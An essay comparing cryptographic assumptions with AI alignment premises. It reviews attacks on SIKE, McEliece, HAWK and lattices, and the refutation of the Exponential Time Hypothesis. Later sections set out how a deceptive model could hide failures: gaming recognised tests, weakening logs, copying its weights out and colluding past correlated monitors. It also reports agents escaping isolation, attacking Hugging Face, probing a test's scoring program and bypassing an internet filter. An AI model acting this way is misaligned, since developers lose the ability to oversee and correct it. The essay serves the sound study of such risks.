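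Surviving a year of public attack was therefore a good sign, but one survivor in four still failed within the next few years. Selection by experts did not obviously help. NIST chose 28 of the original submissions for its second round, and by Bernstein's count 10 of those (36%) failed. One possible reason is that NIST valued speed and small keys, which designers often get by adding structure an attacker can use. Another is that researchers prefer to attack the schemes most likely to become standards, so they find more flaws in those. If so, some of the schemes NIST passed over look sound only because people stopped attacking them.

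SIKE, whose basic idea dates from 2011, lasted longer than most. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation whose solutions, called points, can be added to one another, and an isogeny is a certain kind of map from one such curve to another. The secret in SIKE is a chain of many isogenies between two public curves. Nobody knew a fast way to find the chain, even with a quantum computer. But to agree on a key, each user also had to publish where the chain sent certain points on the first curve.

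In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at KU Leuven, used the extra points to break it. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* reports that the attack took less than an hour on one ordinary computer. It relied on a theorem about gluing two elliptic curves together, which Ernst Kani had published in 1997 without cryptography in mind. One of SIKE's designers was surprised that the more complicated curves in the theorem could reveal anything about elliptic curves, but Kani said he had been using them that way since the 1980s.

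So the means of breaking SIKE was already fourteen years old when the scheme's basic idea appeared. The people who had failed to break it were competent, but they had not tried this method. They had also spent much of their effort on finding a route when nobody publishes the extra points, a problem that still looks hard. Its resistance to attack had made SIKE seem safer than it was, because SIKE depended on the stronger assumption that finding a route is hard even with those points published.

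### McEliece

Robert McEliece proposed his encryption scheme in 1978, a year after RSA. It uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits have been flipped. The receiver secretly chooses a code from a family called binary Goppa codes, which have a fast correction method. She publishes a matrix that lets anyone encode a message but is meant to hide the correction method. The sender encodes his message and flips some bits on purpose.

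In the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme, the message has 2,720 bits, the encoded string has 3,488, and the sender flips 64. An attacker who ignores the hidden structure can pick 2,720 positions, hope that none of the flipped bits is among them, and solve for the message with ordinary algebra. The chance that a random choice avoids all 64 is about one in 2¹⁴³. Cryptographers have refined this approach, called information-set decoding, for decades, but breaking the smallest version this way still takes about 2¹⁵⁰ operations.

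Another approach is to look for the structure of the Goppa code in the public matrix. When an attack of this kind appeared in 2024, Bernstein replied on behalf of the scheme's designers, in *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding* (2024), that confidence in the scheme rests on a long, public series of failures to break it.

The Classic McEliece team's *Notes on recent speculation* (2026) describes a newer paper as the latest in a long line of failed attempts to break the system. That paper's largest demonstration took 64,000 seconds, on a size that software from 2008 breaks in a fifth of a second by information-set decoding. For the smallest real version, its estimates ran from 2⁴⁵⁴ to 2⁶¹⁰ operations, far more than an attacker would need to try all 2²⁵⁶ random seeds from which a user might have made her key. *Notes on recent speculation* also recalls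 a 1991 paper that claimed to break a real version in about 60 hours on a personal computer, but demonstrated the attack only on a toy version with strings of 63 bits.

Six weeks later, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) described a much faster structural attack. The attack is a *distinguisher*, an algorithm that tells a McEliece public key from a matrix of random bits. It sets aside one column of the matrix and finds polynomials that vanish, along with some of their derivatives, at all the other columns. Then it checks whether the polynomials also vanish at the column it set aside. They must if the matrix is a real key, because a real key's columns lie on a hidden curve, but they often don't if the matrix is random.

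The running time is quasipolynomial, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the length of the encoded string. If the multiple is one, the attack takes 2^100 steps when n is 1,024 and 2^400 when n is about a million. An exponential attack that took 2^100 steps at the smaller size would take about 2^100,000 at the larger one.

Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports an estimate of 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations for the new distinguisher, depending on the version of the scheme. The estimates are 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for information-set decoding and at least 2²⁹⁸ for the best earlier structural distinguisher. The new distinguisher also needs at least thirteen million terabytes of storage. Unlike the earlier distinguishers, it comes with a proof that it works.

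The distinguisher does not decrypt anything. It reveals only that a key is a McEliece key, which the designers never claimed to hide. They claim that nobody can recover a message from its encryption. As Ivezic points out, though, Bernstein replied in 2024 both that distinguishing isn't decrypting and that structural attacks take more computation than information-set decoding, and the second claim is no longer true.

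Ghoshal and colleagues extended their method to decrypt messages in quasipolynomial time, but they could prove only half of what this requires and considered it far from practical. On 20 August, Vedenev (2026) proposed a way to recover the secret key from the same polynomials in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*. Apon (2026) replied six days later in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*. Vedenev had assumed that each additional column would supply a full set of new equations, but in experiments the number fell to one per column just before the attack had enough. Apon calculated that breaking the largest version this way would take more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations.

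Vedenev then changed the attack. His October revision needs little more than one run of the distinguisher, and he maintains that none of Apon's objections apply to it. He estimates that it takes 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ operations. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimates about 2¹²⁷ to 2¹⁴⁵ for a related attack, which is still below the level that NIST's categories require. Both estimates leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, and both depend on conditions that nobody has proved for full-size keys. Vedenev has solved three public challenges, two of which nobody had solved before, but Bernstein complained in 2023 that challenges in this series generally flip too few bits, which makes algebraic attacks easier. As of November 2026, nobody had settled whether a real McEliece key could be recovered with so few operations.

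Even if the key recovery fails, the distinguisher changes what we can conclude from the first 48 years of attacks on McEliece. Those years are strong evidence that information-set decoding can't be made much faster, because many people worked on it and gained little, but they were weaker evidence that the hidden structure was safe. Ghoshal and colleagues found their method while trying and failing to build a way to look up a database entry without revealing which one. Its main mathematical tools date from 1878, 1936 and 1954, so anyone could have used them against McEliece from the start.

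### HAWK and seven-round AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the rotation that matches two descriptions of the same lattice in different orientations. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if she could find it efficiently, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that was feasible to find.

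In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected. HAWK's main attraction was its small size, and its designers withdrew it.

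HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The attack took Claude about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. One copy of Claude rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. If the work had stopped after that rejection, it would have looked like another failed attack.

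Anthropic also used Claude against AES. With a 128-bit key, the cipher has ten rounds. The best attacks on seven of them build a huge table of partial results and then look for a match. One step required the attacker to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Claude found a way to label the entries so that all 256 values give the same label and one lookup is enough. Computing the labels takes extra work, and the overall gain is a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still covers only seven of the ten rounds, and nobody will ever carry it out because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

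At first Claude kept giving up. It reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and described AES as the most-studied block cipher. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. People may react the same way. A long record of failed attacks makes an assumption more credible, but it can also persuade attackers to try something else, and the assumption then gets older without being tested much.

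The same researchers tried Claude on less famous ciphers. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps. Claude found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic was still working out the details. For AES, Claude had improved an attack that was impossible to carry out by a factor of a few hundred. These results are what one would expect if AES's reputation reflects real testing and some other ciphers have stayed unbroken partly because few people tried to break them.

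These are a company's reports about its own product, but others can check some of them. The attack on HAWK runs from start to finish, so anyone can see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the attack on AES, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

CryptanalysisBench is a broader test, with 191 tasks drawn mostly from four NIST competitions. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, reports how five leading AI models did on schemes with known practical breaks, schemes with no known practical break, and ciphers in everyday use. The models succeeded 65% to 86% of the time on schemes with known breaks, though they may have read about some of those attacks in training. The results on schemes with no known practical break are more informative. Each model broke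 between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, and between 24 and 61 in weakened versions. The models also found an apparently unknown flaw in a cipher called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Both schemes had been open to public review for years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most famous assumption disproved in 2026 was about 3-SAT, a problem in logic. It starts with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each condition mentions at most three variables. The task is to find values that meet all the conditions, or establish that none exist. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had gradually reduced this to about 2^(0.39n), which is much better but still exponential.

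In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this kind of progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) gives the paper's title as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and lists OpenAI as its only author. Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. Both companies said that internal models had found the central result on 16 October.

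The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, where O hides a constant factor. If that constant is one and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is n when n is 65,536, which is no better than trying every assignment, and n/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶. As n grows further, the exponent eventually falls below εn for any fixed positive ε, which is what a refutation requires.

Refuting P≠NP would require far more, namely an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in at most nᶜ steps for some fixed c. If c is 3 and n is 2²⁵⁶, that is 2⁷⁶⁸ steps, while the new bound is 2 raised to the power 2²⁵⁵. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P≠NP, since such an algorithm would also refute the hypothesis. But P≠NP could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

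The refutation has no practical effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Computers have checked more of this work than people have. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic supplied Lean files too. The complexity theorist Stefan Szeider expected OpenAI's proof to be correct, but warned that people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean meant the same as the one in the paper.

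Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review, but warned that nobody should take their participation as certification (Enter.co, *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*). In November other specialists were already treating the matter as settled. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) worked out what could replace the hypothesis.

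Their replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an older conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured, in effect, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms don't refute this, because n log log n/√log n grows faster than n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below one. Brunner and colleagues proved that most results based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive with slightly weaker exponents. For instance, the old hypothesis ruled out solving a problem on flat maps in 2^(o(√n)) steps, while the 1990 conjecture rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.49). Results that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent don't carry over.

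The hypothesis had lasted 27 years, but the hundreds of papers that relied on it had assumed it without testing it. Far fewer people had tested it by looking for faster 3-SAT algorithms. They kept lowering the constant in the exponent without reaching a floor, which fits the hypothesis about as well as it fits its negation. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised by the result but that Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

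### Survival and the attackers of the time

These records are evidence about the people and machines that did the attacking. SIKE's survival until 2022 showed that isogeny specialists couldn't break it with the methods they knew, but it was much weaker evidence about whether someone who had read Kani's theorem could. HAWK's two years of review were evidence about what a modest number of human reviewers could find, and little evidence about what an AI system with a large budget would find.

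Old failures still count as evidence when a stronger attacker arrives. An attack that a good team tried properly in 1995 without success still doesn't work. One way to find out what the new attacker can do that the old ones couldn't is to let it try. AES lost very little security when Claude attacked seven of its rounds, so its users now have more reason to trust it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, took this view when Anthropic published its November result on lattices. He said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attacks by people with the most powerful tools are the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more.

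Alignment premises have had much less testing than even HAWK. The no-coincidence conjecture and the stability condition for debate date only from 2025. The claim that a model has no deceptive motive is older, but it has to be tested afresh for each new model. The people who test it mostly work for the developers or for a few outside groups that depend on the developers for access. When they find nothing, they often can't tell whether the motive is absent or their method is too weak. A cryptographer can check her method on a weakened cipher whose key she knows. Alignment researchers can similarly train a hostile aim into a model and ask others to find it, but an aim planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

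## What happens when an assumption turns out to be false

SIKE and HAWK failed while they were still candidates for a standard, so hardly anyone had to stop using them. An assumption can also fail after people have come to rely on it. The damage then depends on whether they notice the failure, can work out which systems it affects and how badly, and can replace those systems in time. *Recoverability* is the degree to which they can do this, and it may be a fourth difference between cryptography and alignment. If cryptographers can recover from a false assumption and AI developers can't, someone could reasonably accept an unproven assumption about ciphers and reject an equally well-supported one about AI models.

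### The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices and credited the results to unreleased versions of Claude. The main paper concerned the structured lattices behind two standards that NIST had chosen to withstand quantum computers. The first, ML-KEM, is used to agree on a secret key, and the second, ML-DSA, is used to sign documents and software. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it.

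Learning with errors, the problem behind these schemes, starts from a large table of numbers with one equation in each row. In an unstructured scheme, all the numbers are random. In a structured one, a computer generates most rows by shifting the previous row one place to the right and moving its last number to the front with the sign changed. For example, 3, 5, 1, 2 becomes −2, 3, 5, 1 and then −1, −2, 3, 5, so four numbers determine a table of sixteen. The length of the row is the *degree*, n. *Module-lattice* schemes arrange several of these tables in a square grid, and the number of tables along each side is the *rank*, k. ML-KEM has a degree of 256 and a rank of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version.

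Anthropic's algorithm needs a quantum computer. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that had announced itself the day before, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in the rank k. For fixed k, this is quasipolynomial, like the running time of the distinguisher for McEliece.

Such an attack can be a great advance in theory and useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(50 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^3,200. At n = 32,768, the new attack is faster, with 2^11,250 steps against 2^16,384, but nobody could carry out either.

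CIRG didn't say exactly how many operations the real attack would take. It said that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks need far fewer operations than that, but still far more than anyone can carry out. Moving to larger versions of the standards doesn't help the new attack either, because its advantage over older methods appears only as the degree rises. A user who wants more security from ML-KEM raises the rank and leaves the degree at 256.

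The result refutes a belief, stronger than the hardness assumption, about how fast a quantum attacker's work grows with the degree. Strictly speaking, it does not refute the hardness assumption itself, because n^(log n) eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, which makes the algorithm inefficient.

### Why confidence moved in two directions

As Ryan explains, the most practical attacks ignore a structured lattice's symmetry and treat it as an ordinary lattice. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the symmetry. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic tried and failed to extend the algorithm to widely used systems, and it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it called the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements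 soon, and left open whether they would make real systems any easier to break. It also mentioned that other researchers had used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

The cr.yp.to blog (2026) describes an earlier case in which symmetry made a system vulnerable. Researchers have cited Craig Gentry's system for computing on encrypted data more than 14,000 times, but a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time if it uses the same kind of symmetry as ML-KEM. Bernstein pointed out weaknesses in the underlying problems in 2014, and Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song gave the details of the attack in 2025. The blog remarks that readers are much more likely to have heard of the system than of the attack, so publishing a failure doesn't guarantee that people notice it.

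Confidence in unstructured lattices rose partly because Anthropic looked for faster quantum attacks on them and found none. The same effort had found an attack where there was symmetry to exploit, so its failure on unstructured lattices is stronger evidence than a failure by someone who had never found an attack. The other three papers also strengthened the theory. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that Anthropic's papers show how solving one lattice problem can help to solve another. These connections let cryptographers apply what they know about a well-studied problem to a less familiar one.

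A proof that OpenAI published in August had already given some indirect support to the assumption that lattice problems are hard. It concerned finding the lattice point closest to a given target. Since the late 1990s, theorists had known that even approximate answers are NP-hard to find, meaning that an efficient way to find them would give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP. But they had shown this only for error factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of the dimension n. OpenAI raised the factor to n^(1/400), and within days other people using AI models had raised it almost to √n. Cryptography needs lattice problems to be hard at larger factors, such as n or n^1.5, where theorists have good reason to think that they aren't NP-hard. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, said that the result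 gave him a little more confidence but was "kind of a vibes thing".

Nobody can check a quantum attack by running it, because no suitable quantum computer exists. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published its main claims in Lean, so an ordinary computer can at least check the proofs.

### The review group's advice

CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Organizations that waited would go on using older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move.

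It encouraged the use of *hybrids*, the kind of combination that Wikström recommended. Two parties agree on a secret with each of two schemes and mix the secrets into a single key. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, uses ML-KEM in this way. ML-KEM is usually paired with an older scheme that relies on elliptic curves, which protects users if somebody breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. But a large quantum computer would break the older scheme too, so that scheme wouldn't help against an attack like Anthropic's. ML-KEM would have to be paired with another quantum-resistant scheme that doesn't use lattices, which is why CIRG wanted hybrids to combine different mathematical foundations.

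CIRG also wanted designers to make individual schemes easy to replace. A program that lets its owner choose the encryption scheme in a settings file can switch much faster than one with a single scheme built into every part. Finally, CIRG urged NIST and similar bodies to standardize more varied schemes, even if these were less efficient. NIST has already picked HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. Some signature schemes use only hash functions, and Anthropic's attack doesn't affect them. Other uses have no such backup. The Block reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said systems that compute on encrypted data "desperately need" alternatives to lattices.

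Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. He thought that hurrying to change keys or algorithms was more likely to expose data through a mistake than to prevent an attack. Looking further ahead, Yael Tauman Kalai, a member of CIRG who had worked with Goldwasser on classifying assumptions, told Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* that cryptographers "should really think very hard about the assumptions we are using".

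In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its public-key systems. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem that public-key encryption could be based on.

### Simon's algorithm

Four months before Anthropic's result, cryptographers had faced a more alarming claim. At the end of July Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services whose 1994 quantum algorithm had helped to inspire Shor's, posted a draft that claimed to solve the *dihedral coset problem* in polynomial time. In this problem, you have to find a number s from many quantum states, each of which combines two numbers, x and x + s, where s is always the same but x is random and different each time. Measuring a state reveals only one of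 its two numbers, which looks random by itself, so you can't find s by subtracting. If s has n bits, the best known method takes about 2^(O(√n)) steps. Regev had shown in 2004 that an efficient way to find s would also solve certain lattice problems.

*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) points out that unstructured lattices would not have been a safe alternative, since the claim applied to them directly. Several of Simon's proofs were only sketches. Bernstein, Apon, Simon and others examined them in an online chat group, and by 9 August they had found gaps in two of the main steps. Simon posted a revision on 11 August, and Apon replied the same night with a one-page counterexample.

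These objections left open whether a better proof might rescue the algorithm. On 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that it could not work as claimed. The algorithm labels each quantum state with a number, but after an early step it uses only about the top third of that number's digits. They proved that any algorithm of this type that discards so much can guess the last bit of s only negligibly better than chance. So either Simon's algorithm gives wrong answers or it takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps. They also published the proof in Lean. Ragavan had earlier helped Simon with part of his paper. Simon posted another version in October, but Gupte and her colleagues have not withdrawn their theorem.

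A similar claim by Yilei Chen in April 2024 also lasted only days. Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* records that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug that Chen did not know how to fix.

Cryptographers' ability to correct a false alarm in two weeks is valuable, because anyone who had abandoned lattices in the first week of August would have done so needlessly. But a false alarm is an easy case. Simon had published his steps, and reviewers needed to find only one that didn't work. Their success is little evidence that they would quickly notice a real failure that nobody had announced.

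### Damage that a new scheme can't undo

Replacing a broken encryption scheme protects only the messages sent afterwards. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and store it until he can read it, which Cloudflare calls a harvest-now-decrypt-later attack. If an organization finishes replacing its encryption in 2035, and the last messages it sent under the old scheme must stay secret for twenty years, the old scheme has to remain unbroken until 2055. Late attacks matter less for signatures, because a forger gains little from breaking a scheme after people have stopped accepting its signatures. This is partly why the key-exchange scheme ML-KEM has spread faster than the signature scheme ML-DSA.

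Replacement is also slow. According to MeriTalk, US government agencies must switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives 2035 as the British target too. Even Cloudflare, whose business is running this kind of system, started in 2022 and expects to finish in 2029, as heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* reports. One reason replacement takes so long is that many programs and devices come with their own copy of the cryptography, and somebody has to find and update each one. Cloudflare now expects quantum computers that can break the older schemes to arrive well before 2035. If it is right, some organizations will still be using those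 schemes when that happens.

Work on a replacement can't begin until somebody knows the assumption is false. An eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on it, so the people who sent it may never find out. Anthropic kept its lattice result private for a short time. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reports that cryptographers also heard about it at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

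The delay gave reviewers time to examine the papers before publication, but rumors spread that AI companies had found a way to break the internet's security. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to people like him to reassure the public. Anthropic at least intended to publish, whereas the attack that IBM's designers found in 1974 stayed secret until around 1990.

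### If an alignment premise proved false

Suppose a developer releases a model assuming that her training method does not produce hidden hostile aims, and the assumption is false. Critics of the comparison with cryptography can argue that she would be much worse off than the users of a broken cipher. A cipher does nothing to stop people from finding its weaknesses, but a model with a deceptive motive would have a reason to hide it, because the developer would retrain or withdraw the model if she found out.

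If an assumption about a model's alignment is false, the model might hide the failure or keep developers from correcting it. It could behave well in tests that it recognized, and what else it could do would depend on its abilities and on what people let it do. A model that wrote software for its developer could weaken the programs that record its actions, and a model that examined other models for hostile aims could report that they had none. If the model copied its weights to a computer that the developer didn't control, withdrawing the official version would no longer remove it. Developers already use AI models to write and check software, so they might depend on the model for the work that would reveal the failure.

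This argument holds only if the premise is false and the model also has a hostile aim that it can hide from the particular people and programs checking it. A model might have such an aim but pursue it clumsily, or hide it in conversation but not from someone who examines its weights. Developers can also make concealment harder, for instance by storing records on machines that the model can't change. A lack of visible failures isn't evidence that models are hiding them, since honest models would show none either.

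### The failures at OpenAI

Developers can reply that AI systems have already failed in serious ways, and that people found and contained the failures. The events at OpenAI in 2026 are some of the best evidence for this reply.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability during the attack.

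METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026).

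In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reports that it did so because, in the company's own tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope testers had authorized (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Investigating the July attack was in one respect easier than finding out whether someone has broken a cipher, because the agents left a record that an eavesdropper's victims don't have. About six weeks after the attack, METR could use the agents' tens of thousands of messages to count how many had taken part and say what they seemed to want. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it, and OpenAI moved to contain them a week after the attack had ended. A less conspicuous target might not have noticed the attack.

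The July attack also provides little evidence about deceptive motives. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to learn about their test, and they discussed it in messages that investigators could later read. A model with a deceptive motive would try to avoid leaving such messages. The assumption that OpenAI had isolated the agents was false, as was any assumption that they would respect the limits of the test, and both assumptions matter for safety.

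It is encouraging that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, when its tests went badly. As with HAWK, the withdrawal came before the public depended on the model. However, the tests found the problem because the model overstepped its limits during them, and a model that recognized that it was being tested could have avoided doing so.

OpenAI contained the July failure, but that did not prevent another. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It noticed this failure itself and reacted much faster than in July, but the same general kind of assumption, that it could keep its agents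 inside a boundary, had again turned out to be false.

A list of known failures doesn't show how many were missed, but researchers could estimate that number if they had two independent ways of looking. Suppose the first method finds ten failures, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second method found four of the first method's ten, so it probably finds about 40% of all failures, which puts the total at about twenty. Together the methods found fourteen, so about six remain. The estimate will be too low if some models can hide failures from both methods, so it works best for failures that no model is trying to conceal.

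Developers might still get a useful warning, as RSA users do from each new factoring record, if hostile aims first appeared in models that were bad at hiding them. The warning's value would depend on whether developers found out why the training method had produced those aims and changed the method, or only retrained each flagged model until it passed.

### Finding a replacement

Once developers know that a premise is false, they need something to replace the affected models. Last year's model may not help, because it probably came from much the same training method. Using it would be like replacing one structured lattice with another after somebody had found a way to exploit the symmetry. A bank that loses confidence in ML-KEM will be able to switch to HQC, which isn't based on lattices. Developers similarly need a model made in a different way, or people who can still do the work without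 one. The more work they have handed over to models, the longer it will take to get it back.

The developer could try to build the equivalent of a hybrid, with two models that check each other. In cryptography, a hybrid works if its two schemes are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but two AI models might also cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them worked together. The developer would therefore have to defend two more alignment premises, that her models don't share a fault and that they won't help each other hide one.

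Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done, just as changing a cipher does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Software the model wrote is still in use, and later models may have learned from text it produced. Developers who kept good records could go back and check this work if they had enough people or trustworthy programs.

CIRG's advice partly applies to AI. AI companies could keep a working alternative and practise switching to it before they know which premise will fail. This would help with failures like the ones at OpenAI, which left time to respond. It would help very little if the first serious failure were irreversible, because the outcome would then depend almost entirely on how likely the premise was to be true.

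## How much confidence an untested but precise assumption can bear

If the first serious failure of an AI system could be irreversible, people need to know beforehand how likely the assumption behind its alignment is to be true. Most people's confidence that factoring is hard comes mainly from failed attacks. A new assumption has no failed attacks behind it, however precisely it is stated, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs other grounds for confidence.

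### Grounds that don't depend on attackers

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Nobody has proved it, yet most mathematicians who have thought about it are extremely confident it is true. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks what this confidence is based on.

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all whole numbers are larger than that, and some patterns in number theory break down only for very large numbers. Gowers is more impressed by a model that treats the primes as random. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. The model picks numbers at random at roughly that rate, leaving out multiples of small numbers, and so predicts how many ways an even number splits into two primes. An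 even multiple of 3 should split in about twice as many ways as the even numbers next to it, because subtracting a prime other than 3 from it never leaves a multiple of 3. For example, 96 splits in seven ways, 94 in five and 98 in three. For larger numbers the predictions are remarkably accurate. The model predicts more than 10¹⁵ ways for every even number beyond the range that computers have checked, so if it is right, there is almost no chance that any of them has none.

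This argument treats quantities as independent because nobody knows of a reason for them to be connected. People can use it as soon as they think of a conjecture, but it can mislead them if there is a connection nobody has noticed. Someone who knew no number theory would say that e^(π√163) had about a two in a trillion chance of lying within a trillionth of a whole number. It does lie that close, at 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, and there is a mathematical reason why. The hidden curve in a McEliece key is a connection of this kind too.

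In AI, it is easy to build safeguards whose mistakes are correlated. Suppose ten monitoring programs each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in ten billion will get past all ten. But if a developer trained all ten on the same examples, they may well miss the same actions, and a deceptive model would look for actions that all of them miss.

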